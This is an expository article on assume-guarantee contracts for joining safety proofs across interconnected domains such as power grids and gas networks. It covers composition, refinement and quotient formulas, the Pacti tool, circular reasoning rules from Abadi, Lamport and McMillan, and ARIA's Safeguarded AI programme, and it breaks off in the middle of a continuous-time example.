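# Assume-guarantee contracts: joining safety proofs across interconnected bounded domains

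## Why prove connected domains safe one at a time?

An assume-guarantee contract, written (A, G), is a statement that one part of a larger system satisfies the guarantee G as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. Computer scientists developed these contracts in the 1970s and 1980s to prove things about programs that run side by side, and control engineers later applied them to physical machinery. Contracts are attractive because they divide the work of a proof. If every part has a contract, and each part's assumption follows from what the other parts guarantee, then separate proofs about the parts may combine into a proof about the whole, though the exact conditions for this are subtle.

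The method has a new use in AI safety. Some researchers want AI systems to run electricity grids, supply chains or laboratories only after someone has mathematically proved that the systems will stay within agreed limits. Nobody has a model of the whole world to use in such a proof, so the proposal relies on models of limited parts of it, and those parts affect each other.

### What a safety proof covers

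A safety proof always concerns a model, such as one of a water tank 10 metres deep. In this model, a pump raises the level by at most 0.5 metres a minute, and nothing else adds water. A controller reads the level once a minute and runs the pump for the next minute only if the reading is below 9 metres. If the level starts at 9.5 metres or less, it never exceeds 9.5 metres. When the reading is 9 metres or more, the pump stays off and the level cannot rise. When the reading is below 9 metres, the level stays below 9.5 metres for the whole minute. In both cases the level is still 9.5 metres or less at the next reading, so the same argument applies to every later minute.

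The levels up to 9.5 metres form an *invariant set*, meaning a set of states that a system never leaves once inside. Since the whole set lies below the brim, the tank never overflows. This argument covers every possible history of the tank, which no amount of testing could do, but it applies only to the tank as modelled. If the water company raises its supply pressure and the pump now delivers 1.2 metres a minute, a reading of 8.9 metres leads to a level of 10.1 and the tank overflows. The reasoning is still valid, but its premise about the pump's rate is no longer true.

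A *component* is any part that someone verifies by itself. In this example it is the tank with its pump and controller, but it could also be a program or an entire grid. A component's *environment* is everything outside it that can affect it, such as the water company. An *interface variable* is a quantity through which one component affects another, such as the supply pressure. A *bounded domain* is a part of the world with a stated boundary, engineered so that a model can cover what happens inside it. One example is a bottling plant with metered connections for water and power.

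A *safety property*, such as "the tank never overflows", states that something bad never happens. If it is false, the violation appears in the record at a definite moment. A *liveness property*, such as "an empty tank eventually fills again", states that something good eventually happens. No finite record can refute it, because the refill could still come later. The distinction is important when components rely on each other. In practice, an engineer can often replace a liveness property with a safety property by adding a deadline, as in "an empty tank fills again within six hours".

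### Why not check the whole system at once?

Checking components separately keeps the number of states manageable. A component with 100 possible states is easy to check exhaustively, and ten such components checked one at a time have 1,000 states in total. Combined in one model, they have 100^10, or 10^20, joint states, which would take a computer more than 3,000 years to visit at a billion per second. For small systems, a single model is a better choice than contracts because it includes every neighbour, so no assumption about a neighbour can be wrong.

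Grumberg and Long (1994) call this the state explosion problem, because the number of states in a system generally grows exponentially with the number of parallel processes. Going from ten components to twenty squares the number of states. Symbolic methods, which store a whole set of states as one formula, postpone the problem, for some designs by a long way, but do not eliminate it. Physical quantities make checking harder still. A voltage or a water level has no finite list of values to go through, so the checker must reason about regions, as in the tank proof.

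There is also an organisational reason, which for grids and markets may matter more than computing time. Different companies own the parts, keep their models confidential and change their equipment without asking each other. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, treats this as a separate open problem: a regulator should be able to accept a vendor's safety case, or one team build on another's verified component, without seeing everything behind it. A joint model would require every company's details and a new proof after every change. With contracts, an owner who replaces a component only has to show that the new one satisfies the existing contract.

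### Where conditional proofs came from

Early work dealt with programs that run at the same time and interfere with each other. Susan Owicki's 1975 doctoral thesis, written under David Gries, gave a method for proving each program separately and then checking that no step of either can falsify a statement the other's proof depends on. That check needs the inner steps of both proofs, so it must be repeated whenever one program is rewritten. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy (1981) studied processes that exchange messages. They gave each process an explicit assumption about its environment, so that it could be proved without looking inside its neighbours. Cliff Jones (1983) did the same for programs that share memory, using a rely-condition for the interference a program must tolerate and a guarantee-condition for the most interference it may cause. Pnueli (1985), in *In Transition From Global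 to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, brought this modular style into temporal logic, a notation for describing how a system's states follow one another over time. From 1986, Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract" brought the idea to everyday programming. Code that calls a routine must first meet a precondition, and can then rely on a postcondition.

Meyer's contracts are the best known, but the earlier work is closer to what connected domains need. A precondition in Meyer's contracts has to hold when a routine is called, whereas a gas-burning power station needs the pressure in the pipe to hold all the time, even as its own behaviour affects that pressure.

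*Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*, an older paper that Microsoft put online in 2016, describes the resulting procedure plainly. When someone divides a system into components, each component's environment consists of the other components, though people usually leave this unsaid. To reason about one component, they must state what they assume about the others and then prove that the others satisfy those assumptions. The paper's main theorem reduces verifying a complex system to proofs about a simpler, higher-level description and about one detailed component at a time.

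### Guaranteed-safe AI and its appetite for models

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the AI version of this ambition its name. It is a position paper, so it argues for a research agenda and reports no finished system. The agenda has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it, including what the modellers are unsure of;
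- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that outsiders can audit, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the tank example, the world model includes the pump rate and the reading interval, the specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres, and the verifier checks the invariant-set argument. For harder systems, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker certificates, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure. They use "safety" to mean any important requirement on behaviour, which is broader than the technical sense above.

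A verifier needs a world model to check whether an AI system's outputs would cause harm. Without one, it can only check how those outputs relate to the system's inputs. A grid controller, for example, outputs a list of numbers, and whether those numbers cut off a hospital's power depends on the grid.

Under the most demanding clause in the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of overstating them. Dalrymple and colleagues soften this in several ways. The model needs only enough detail for the specification at hand. Where people are too complicated to predict, it can list things they might do, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for each one. The model may also be wrong, provided someone can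 bound how often. If it errs with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. But with an error rate of one in a thousand per step, that bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers have built adequate models of the operating environment by hand where that environment is known or controllable, as for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. They concede that hand-made models may never be accurate enough for AI systems in direct contact with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Machine learning would then have to produce the models, and showing that they predict well would be a separate problem.

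Bounding a domain makes it easier to model, because a wall, a meter or a current limiter rules out effects that the model would otherwise have to describe. An AI system that can act on the world only through a few rated connections has few relevant effects to model, but if it can also send emails, the relevant effects have no obvious limit.

Yet a bounded domain can still be affected by the domains it connects to. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of the British programme, gives the example of a lockdown that changes the pattern of demand on the power grid. An epidemic model and a grid model may each be excellent and still miss this effect, because neither covers the link between the two domains. A component can also change its own environment. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without incident. If human drivers get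 used to such cars and grow more aggressive around them, that record no longer supports the safety claim.

An assume-guarantee contract is one way to deal with this openness. The grid operator's proof would assume that demand stays within a stated band and changes no faster than a stated rate. These assumptions work like the list of things people might do, except that someone on the other side of the boundary must prove each one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend splitting a proof obligation among components in this way, but acknowledge that some AI components have no formal specification to start from. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can even name all the relevant effects.

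### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The British programme comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that funds research it considers unlikely to happen otherwise. ARIA committed £59 million to it. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to demonstrate what he called a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help human experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller so that a proof about it is feasible. A controller would go into use only if its proof had passed a verified checker. One of his sample specifications requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

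He aimed to demonstrate better performance and robustness than existing operations in at least one narrow domain. His examples included grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. He also wanted models from different domains to work together, as in the lockdown example. By April 2025, nine teams across the UK had funding for the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

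Then general-purpose AI improved faster than the plan had allowed for. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the machine-learning strand just before applications for its main phase closed. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway.

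Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, wrote the revised thesis of May 2026. It moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools: a common mathematical language for different kinds of models, and software in which large numbers of AI agents can write and check proofs. Ammann also judges a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where she sees an urgent need, because AI is getting better at attack, and a precedent. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The approach was held back because the effort of proof scaled badly with the size of the system, and she expects AI to reduce that effort.

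Grids and supply chains remain in the plan as later applications, once the tools have matured. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and confirms that the agency dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. Projects from the first call will continue to their scheduled end. In one of them, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

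The programme ends in 2027. In May 2026 part of the applications budget was still unspent, and Ammann left open whether another call for applications would follow in the final year. She gives no date for energy or supply chains because, she says, progress in AI is too uncertain to forecast how far the tools will reach.

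## What is an assume-guarantee contract, and how do two contracts combine?

By the 2010s, researchers had produced many contract theories for software, timing and physical systems, each with its own definitions. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) worked out what these theories share. In their most general definition, a contract consists of a set of components that count as correct and a set of environments in which those components have to work. The most direct way to specify both sets is to write down an assumption A and a guarantee G. The work was motivated by problems in industry, where a car maker, for example, buys subsystems from suppliers who use different methods and tools. Benveniste and colleagues report that incomplete information about the conditions in which a part will operate is a recurrent cause of rework between these companies.

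One electricity grid and one large plant are enough to show how the theory works. The grid supplies alternating current at about 50 hertz (Hz), and this frequency sags when consumption outruns generation. The two owners have written these contracts:

- The grid assumes that the plant's load is at most 100 megawatts (MW), and guarantees a frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz.
- The plant assumes a frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, and guarantees a load of at most 90 MW.

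### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A *behaviour* is a complete record of the variables, here the load and the frequency at every moment. A and G are sets of behaviours. To keep the example short, we treat a behaviour as a single pair of readings, such as (85 MW, 50.1 Hz). The same formulas apply to full histories, where "load above 100 MW" would mean "above 100 MW at some moment".

A component is also a set of behaviours, namely all those it can take part in. A component M *implements* the contract (A, G) if every behaviour of M that lies in A also lies in G:

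M ∩ A ⊆ G

An environment E is legal for the contract if all its behaviours lie in A (E ⊆ A). A grid that holds 50 Hz at 95 MW and blacks out at 120 MW implements the grid contract, because the contract's guarantee applies only up to 100 MW.

The condition for implementing a contract can also be written M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A. This suggests a standard form. The *saturated* version of a contract replaces G by G ∪ ¬A, "the guarantee holds or the assumption fails". For the two contracts above, the saturated guarantees are:

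- grid: the frequency is between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz, or the load is above 100 MW;
- plant: the load is at most 90 MW, or the frequency is outside 49.5 to 50.5 Hz.

Saturating a contract changes neither its implementations nor its legal environments. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin proved this in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, along with the correctness of several operations described below, using Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. Once saturated, two contracts with the same meaning have the same guarantee set, so contracts can be compared by comparing sets. The formulas below apply to saturated contracts unless stated otherwise.

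A contract is *consistent* if at least one component can implement it, and *compatible* if it has at least one legal environment. A contract is inconsistent if, for example, it has no assumption and guarantees a frequency both above 50.2 Hz and below 49.8 Hz. It is incompatible if it assumes a load both below 100 MW and above 120 MW. Such contradictions can arise by accident when someone combines contracts, and incompatibility is easy to miss. An incompatible contract's assumption never holds, so every component implements it, and proving that one does gives no assurance about its behavior.

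These definitions apply to each behaviour separately. Checking a rule against leaking secrets requires comparing behaviours with one another, and *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) offers a more general theory for such rules.

### Composing the grid and the plant

*Composition* yields the contract of the connected pair. For two saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the composed contract (A, G) is:

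G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The formula for G requires both components to meet their contracts. Each component helps ensure that the other's assumption holds, so the environment only has to ensure the rest. A is therefore the largest set of behaviours for which A ∩ G ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂, which means that if the environment respects A and both components meet their contracts, both original assumptions hold. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) describes the composed contract as the strongest one that a system satisfies when its components meet theirs individually. Benveniste and colleagues show that the order of composition does not matter. Combining the grid and the plant before adding a gas network gives the same result as combining the plant and the gas network before adding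 the grid.

In the example, each side's guarantee implies the other side's assumption. A load of at most 90 MW is also at most 100 MW, and the band from 49.8 to 50.2 Hz lies inside the band from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz. The environment therefore seems to have no assumptions left to satisfy.

The formulas give a different answer. Each saturated guarantee has two ways of being true, so there are four combinations to examine:

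| | Plant: load at most 90 MW | Plant: frequency outside 49.5–50.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| **Grid: frequency 49.8–50.2 Hz** | normal operation | impossible |
| **Grid: load above 100 MW** | impossible | both assumptions fail |

The joint guarantee therefore allows normal operation and also one bad case, in which the load is above 100 MW while the frequency is outside 49.5 to 50.5 Hz. At 130 MW and 48 Hz, neither owner has broken a contract. The grid owner doesn't have to keep the frequency in range because the plant draws too much, and the plant owner doesn't have to limit the load because the frequency is out of range. Kanno and colleagues call this problem circularity, where each side violates its guarantee on the grounds that the other has violated its assumption.

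The first part of the composed assumption, A₁ ∩ A₂, covers loads up to 100 MW at frequencies between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. The second part, ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), covers everything except normal operation and the bad case. Normal operation lies in A₁ ∩ A₂, so the two parts together contain every behaviour except the bad case. The contract for the pair therefore guarantees that the load is at most 90 MW and the frequency is between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz, unless both the load is above 100 MW and the frequency is outside 49.5 to 50.5 Hz.

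This contract is valid, but it excludes the bad case only by assumption. The grid and the plant together determine both quantities, so no third party can make the assumption true. The bad case is also plausible, since an overload pulls the frequency down, and a plant whose controls misbehave at low frequency might well draw more power. Ruling out this case requires a further argument, usually about which side could fail first.

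### A plant that guarantees only 110 MW

Now suppose the plant's owner can guarantee no better than 110 MW. The guarantee no longer implies the grid's assumption, as comparing the two numbers shows. The composition formulas still return a contract, because they apply to any pair of contracts.

That contract is much weaker. Its joint guarantee allows any load above 100 MW and up to 110 MW, at any frequency. Its assumption has to exclude all of these cases, along with those in which the load is above 110 MW and the frequency is outside 49.5 to 50.5 Hz. With the 90 MW plant, problems could arise only if both sides were outside their normal limits at once. Here the plant can draw 105 MW without breaking its contract, and the grid's contract then sets no limit on the frequency. An argument about which side fails first does not rule this out, because the plant has not failed.

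The owners could fix this by proving that the grid holds its frequency up to 110 MW, or by fitting the plant with a limiter. An outside quantity may also control the load. Suppose the plant draws at most 50 + 10n MW when n furnaces are running, and the production schedule allows up to six, which gives the 110 MW. The grid's assumption then becomes a condition on the schedule, n ≤ 5. The owners can ask an identifiable person to meet this condition, unlike a condition on the load itself. Benveniste and colleagues count finding such incompatibilities among the main benefits of the method, since without explicit assumptions engineers often discover them only when they connect the finished parts.

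### Replacing a component without new proofs elsewhere

A contract (A₁, G₁) *refines* a contract (A₂, G₂) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

If a new model of the plant tolerates 49.0 to 51.0 Hz and draws at most 80 MW, its contract refines the original plant contract, because it works in more environments and has a tighter load limit. The contract of a model that draws only 60 MW but needs 49.9 to 50.1 Hz does not refine the original. The grid guarantees only 49.8 to 50.2 Hz, so the frequency could be 49.85 Hz, where that model's load guarantee no longer applies.

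Refinement allows replacement because the grid owner's proof used no information about the plant beyond its contract. Any component that implements the refined contract also implements the old one, so every statement the grid owner relied on is still true. Any environment that was legal for the old contract is also legal for the refined one, so the grid is still a legal environment for the plant.

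Composition preserves refinement. If a new grid contract refines the old grid contract, and a new plant contract refines the old plant contract, then the composition of the new contracts refines the composition of the old ones. Both owners can therefore upgrade at the same time without consulting each other. Benveniste and colleagues treat this as the central purpose of composition. Suppliers who build separately to their own contracts should produce parts that, once connected, meet the system-level contract.

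### Several requirements on one component

A component often has to meet requirements that different teams wrote. Suppose that an emergency rule applies to the plant in addition to its original contract: when the frequency is below 49.5 Hz but at least 49.0 Hz, the load must be at most 40 MW. The *conjunction* of the two contracts is:

A = A₁ ∪ A₂ and G = G₁ ∩ G₂

The combined contract covers frequencies from 49.0 to 50.5 Hz and sets a limit of 40 MW in the lower part of that range and 90 MW in the rest. It is the least demanding contract that refines both originals, a result Kastenbaum and colleagues also proved in Coq.

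Some tools offer a different operation called *merging*, which produces a contract that assumes A₁ ∩ A₂ and promises both guarantees only while both assumptions hold. Merging would be a mistake for the emergency rule, because the frequency cannot be below 49.5 Hz and above it at the same time. The merged assumption would never hold, so the merged contract would be incompatible. Merging suits requirements whose conditions normally hold together. For example, an electrical engineer may assume a steady frequency while a cooling engineer assumes river water below 25 °C, and the merged contract then covers the plant's normal operation.

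### What must a missing component do?

Designers often know the contract for the whole system and for one component, and want to know what the remaining component must achieve. The *quotient* answers this. According to Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, in *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, nobody had an explicit formula for it before their project found one. If (A, G) is the target for the whole system and (A′, G′) the contract of the existing component, the missing component's contract has

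assumption: A ∩ G′

guarantee: (A′ ∩ G) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)

The missing component may assume that the target's assumption holds and that the existing component meets its contract. It must deliver the target guarantee and ensure that the existing component's assumption holds. The quotient is the least demanding contract that satisfies these requirements. The composition of a candidate contract with the existing one refines the target exactly when the candidate refines the quotient, so whoever builds the missing component has as much freedom as possible.

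Suppose a regulator requires a frequency of 49.8 to 50.2 Hz with no conditions, and the grid keeps its contract as above. By the formula, the plant's load must then be at most 100 MW whatever the frequency.

The 90 MW plant fails this test. Its guarantee lapses when the frequency leaves 49.5 to 50.5 Hz, and its contract then allows it to draw 130 MW, which is the bad case again. A plant that guarantees 90 MW at every frequency passes. The quotient reveals the circular gap and shows that making one side's guarantee unconditional is one way to close it. That may be expensive for the plant's owner, because the controls would have to work during the disturbances that the original contract excluded.

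### Computing the operations with Pacti

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) notes that people find contracts intuitive to write, but operations on them are often hard to compute intuitively. Pacti, an open-source Python package, automates several of these operations. *Pacti* (2023), the paper that introduced it, applies it to areas including autonomous systems, synthetic biology and digital circuits. In *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024), the contracts consist of linear inequalities, such as "load ≤ 50 + 10n".

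Much of the work in composing two contracts is removing variables, since the combined contract should mention only quantities visible from outside the pair. *Pacti* emphasizes this restriction because contracts that keep their internal variables grow with every composition. Deleting the unwanted variables would lose information, so the tool has to work out what the rest of the contract implies about them.

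The furnace example shows how this works for an assumption. The grid needs load ≤ 100, and the plant provides load ≤ 50 + 10n. To remove the load, the tool looks for the weakest condition on n under which every load that the plant permits is acceptable to the grid:

for all loads: (load ≤ 50 + 10n) implies (load ≤ 100)

The answer is n ≤ 5. Without the plant's inequality as context, the tool would have to find a condition on n that makes every possible load acceptable, and no such condition exists.

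For a guarantee, the tool searches for the strongest statement that still follows. For example, if a transformer's temperature in °C is at most 20 + 0.5 × load, and the load is at most 90 MW, removing the load leaves "the temperature is at most 65 °C".

When an exact composition is unavailable, Pacti may compute one that assumes more about the environment or guarantees less, but never one that assumes less or guarantees more. The computed composition is weaker than the exact one, so anything an engineer proves from it also holds for the real pair of components. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses compositions computed this way to diagnose faults.

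Testing does not yet have comparable support. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* leaves open whether the established methods for testing a single property remain sound when applied to contracts. This matters for any supplier who has a test record but no proof.

### Contracts about behaviour over time

The inequalities above do not represent time, so they cannot express a requirement such as "the frequency keeps returning to within 0.05 Hz of 50 Hz". Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extended Pacti to contracts that can. Other tools could already check whether one temporal contract refines another, but Narter, Zhao and Incer knew of no other tool that could compute a composition or a quotient expressed only in the interface variables.

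GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity (1)) is a restricted form of temporal logic. Each assumption or guarantee can contain conditions on the start, conditions that hold at every step, and liveness conditions that must keep recurring forever. The restriction makes computation easier, but removing a variable can produce a result that GR(1) cannot express, such as "from some moment on, s is true permanently". Narter and colleagues therefore compute approximations. They take a short window of consecutive time steps and treat the load at each step as a separate variable, which leaves a finite problem for an automatic solver. They handle each starting, permanent and recurring condition separately.

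They prove that the results always err on the safe side. They also compared the procedure's results with exact answers on 16,000 random cases and found none that were unsound. Excluding trivial problems, the procedure found the exact answer in 78.6% of cases when weakening a guarantee, but in only 35.3% when strengthening an assumption. The cases were random formulas rather than engineering contracts, but the results suggest that the method will sometimes reject a safe design because it requires more of the environment than necessary. Similarly, a successful refinement check proves refinement, but refinement may still hold when the check fails.

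The case study is an emergency-braking system with three components: a supervisor that issues speed commands, the vehicle that follows them, and a unit that predicts the remaining distance to an obstacle. Composing the supervisor with the vehicle revealed a condition missing from both contracts: the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away whenever no hazard warning is active. The supervisor's warnings cover distances only up to 15 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres, it may command a speed below 2 metres per second, which the vehicle's contract does not allow while the car is in its "moving" mode. The gap is easy to miss because each contract looks reasonable by itself. The quotient gave the requirements for a replacement supervisor, and a check in Pacti showed that the existing one meets them. Computing the full composition and the quotient took a median of 0.93 seconds. Most of the numbers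 in the contracts are illustrative; only the 10- and 15-metre warning thresholds come from an earlier driving study.

The run time depends mainly on how many variables the tool has to remove. In one family of true-or-false problems, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six, and eight variables took more than ten minutes. With linear inequalities, the tool took less than 0.8 seconds for up to eight variables. Going from one to eight recurring conditions raised the time only from 0.03 to 0.22 seconds. An exact method based on automata is more sensitive to the number of recurring conditions and less sensitive to the number of removed variables. On a different set of problems, it took 62 seconds for five recurring conditions and more than 300 for six, but it removed seven variables in 7.8 seconds, while the tool took 137.

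This is fairly good news for bounded domains, because the removed variables are the ones that connect the components. Composing the contracts of a grid and a plant that share two quantities takes little computation, however complicated each is inside, although someone must still prove that each implements its contract. The braking study required removing five variables, and Narter and colleagues leave larger systems to future work. The study's components also form a one-way chain from supervisor to vehicle to predictor. A real car's speed changes its distance to the obstacle, but the contracts treat the measured distance as an outside input, so the study doesn't address circular dependence like that between the grid and the plant.

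## When may two domains each rely on the other?

A gas-fired power station needs pressure in its supply pipe. If the gas network's compressors run on diesel, the owners can do their proofs one after the other. The network's owner guarantees at least 40 bar and assumes nothing about the station. The station's owner assumes at least 40 bar and guarantees at least 5 MW. Together the two proofs show that the station always supplies at least 5 MW.

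*Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives the general form of this one-way rule. If the first component guarantees some intermediate property, and the second guarantees P whenever that property holds, then the connected pair guarantees P. The rule applies to whole histories, so it works for liveness properties as well as safety properties.

The rule also extends to larger networks, as long as no chain of influence returns to its starting point. If a component misses its guarantee, one of its suppliers must have missed one too, and so on upstream to a component with no suppliers. That component relies on no other component's guarantee, so it must meet its own, and the original failure is impossible. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) uses this argument to prove the rule for quantities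 that change continuously.

Suppose the compressors are electric and run on the station's power. The network guarantees 40 bar if it gets 5 MW, and the station guarantees 5 MW if it gets 40 bar. Concluding from this that both guarantees hold unconditionally is circular reasoning. Rushby (2011) notes in *Composing Safe Systems* that the conclusion follows only "under various technical conditions".

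### Promises to act

Suppose a blackout has stopped both the station and the compressors. The station's owner promises to generate eventually if pressure eventually returns, and the network's owner promises to restore pressure eventually if power eventually returns. Neither owner breaks a promise if both systems stay down forever. Rushby's 2001 report gives a simpler example of the same failure. One program waits until y = 1 and then sets x to 1, while the other waits until x = 1 and then sets y to 1. If both variables start at 0, they stay at 0.

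In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) use a pair of programs to show that whether two domains can rely on each other depends on the kind of promise they make. One program repeatedly copies d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. Each program can truthfully promise "mine is always 0 if yours is always 0", and both variables do stay at 0. Each can also truthfully promise "mine is eventually 1 if yours is eventually 1", but neither variable ever becomes 1. The first promise is a safety property, so one of the programs would have to take a specific step to break it, while the second can fail without any such step.

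Owners who rely on each other to restart therefore need at least one promise that doesn't depend on the other owner restarting first. This is why grid operators keep some generators that can start without outside power. Deadlines help show when such a promise is missing. Suppose the station can run by noon only if there is pressure by eleven, and the network can have pressure by eleven only if there is power by ten. Each promise then depends on an earlier one, so someone has to promise the first supply unconditionally.

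### Promises not to misbehave

For safety properties, the circular argument can work. Suppose the owners compare readings once a minute and have proved the following:

- if the pressure has been at least 40 bar in every minute so far, the station also supplies at least 5 MW in the next minute;
- if the supply has been at least 5 MW in every minute so far, the pressure is also at least 40 bar in the next minute.

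Both quantities are within their limits in the first minute. If either limit were ever broken, there would be a first minute in which that happened. Both limits would have held in every earlier minute, so the two proofs show that both hold in that minute too, which is a contradiction. This is induction over time, and it needs the safe start as much as the contracts. After a blackout, the contracts are still true, but they no longer guarantee that either quantity stays within its limit.

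The argument also requires a physical time lag. Gas already in the pipe may keep the pressure up for a minute after the compressors lose power. If the pipe stored too little gas, the network's owner could not prove the second statement.

Rushby describes a real case of mutual reliance in the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for networks in safety-critical machinery. The computers on such a network must keep their clocks synchronised, and they must agree on which of them are working. Each task relies on the other, but the dependence is not circular, because synchronisation in round t relies on the agreement reached in round t − 1, which relies on synchronisation in round t − 2.

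### Abadi and Lamport's extra step

Abadi and Lamport built this lag into the definition of a contract. For every n, if the assumption holds for the first n states of a history, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. The guarantee therefore cannot fail until at least one step after the assumption does.

The plain reading, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", is too weak because it applies to a history as a whole. A plant could break its guarantee on Monday and be excused because the grid broke the assumption on Tuesday. The saturated contracts for the grid and the 90 MW plant use this reading, so they allow the case of 130 MW at 48 Hz. Requiring the guarantee to last exactly as long as the assumption is still too weak, because both sides could fail in the same step and each failure would excuse the other.

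The stricter contract should be little harder for a supplier to meet. The plain reading allows extra behaviour only from a component that can predict its environment's failure. Abadi and Lamport argue that no component can, so the same implementations satisfy both. This assumes that a component cannot react to its neighbour's change within the same step.

Two programs that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger illustrate mutual reliance. One program changes only a, and the other changes only b. In a detailed version, the first program copies b, compares the copy with a, and then subtracts. If b changed in the meantime, the program might subtract an outdated value. Its proof therefore assumes that b changes only while b is the larger number, and the other program's proof assumes the same about a. Both assumptions hold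 because each program changes its number only when that number is the larger. Two controllers that act on slightly old readings of each other's output need a similar rule about when each may act.

Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem covers any number of components. Each component's assumption must follow from the safety parts of the components' guarantees and of the whole system's assumption about its surroundings. A neighbour's liveness guarantee, that it will eventually act, therefore can't be used to satisfy an assumption. In practice, Abadi and Lamport keep the assumption as a safety property and move any liveness condition into the guarantee, as in "if the receiver keeps responding, the sender keeps sending".

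Simultaneous changes can also make a proof fail. Abadi and Lamport connect two message queues, each holding N items, and want to prove that the pair behaves like one queue holding 2N + 1 (the extra item sits in the link between them). The proof fails if the contracts assume that the parties act one at a time, because two neighbours of the second queue might change its inputs in the same step. The second queue's contract assumes this won't happen, but no other contract guarantees it. The proof works once they add the condition that different components never change their outputs simultaneously. Two domain operators would have to enforce such a condition or write contracts that allow for simultaneous changes.

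### McMillan's rule

Kenneth McMillan put the same idea into a form that software can check one component at a time. The statement "p constrains q" means that q holds at time t whenever p has held at every earlier time. In temporal logic it is

¬(p U ¬q)

where U stands for "until": p never holds right up to a moment at which q fails. The rule for two components is then:

- the first component ensures that P₂ constrains P₁;
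- the second component ensures that P₁ constrains P₂;
- therefore P₁ and P₂ always hold when the two are connected.

Time 0 has no earlier times, so the two premises require both properties to hold at the start. Rushby and colleagues proved the rule sound with PVS, a program for writing and checking proofs. Their first attempt was long and difficult, but the final proof is only a few lines long, and its core is the induction over time described above. The proof covers two components.

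In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), McMillan extended the rule to networks of statements that rely on each other. When proving a statement at time t, the user may assume some of the others up to t and some only up to t − 1. The rule is valid for a finite network if every loop contains at least one assumption that stops at t − 1. This relaxes the requirement on the gas network and the station, because the station may respond to the pressure at once if the pipe stores enough gas.

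The extension also allows some circular arguments about liveness. McMillan's example is a processor that starts instructions before earlier ones have finished. An instruction finishes only if its inputs arrive, and its inputs arrive only if other instructions finish. The instruction that produces an input enters the machine at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it, so the proof for instructions entering at time t can assume success for those that entered by t − 1. This argument reduced the problem to five checks with at most 20 state variables each. They took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz computer and covered any number of registers and execution units.

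A warehouse that needs repaired trucks and a repair shop that needs parts from the warehouse could rely on each other. If each parts order depends only on repairs requested earlier, and each repair only on parts ordered earlier, the owners can prove that every request is eventually met. This proof doesn't work for the stopped station and compressors, because each needs the other to restart first.

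*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), a paper from work funded by ARIA, gives a recent version of the step-by-step argument. It certifies a component by two checks. First, if the component's state is safe and its input meets the assumption, its next state must be safe. Second, every safe state must produce an output that meets the guarantee. The output depends only on the current state, so a bad input cannot affect the output until the next step. Every component therefore has a built-in lag, and the method allows feedback loops. The paper concentrates on the mathematics and leaves practical software to future work.

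### When there is no next step

Pressure and frequency change continuously, and between any two moments there is always another. This can defeat the induction argument completely. Consider two quantities that drive each other:

x′ = √|y|, y′ = √|x|, with x = y = 0 at time 0

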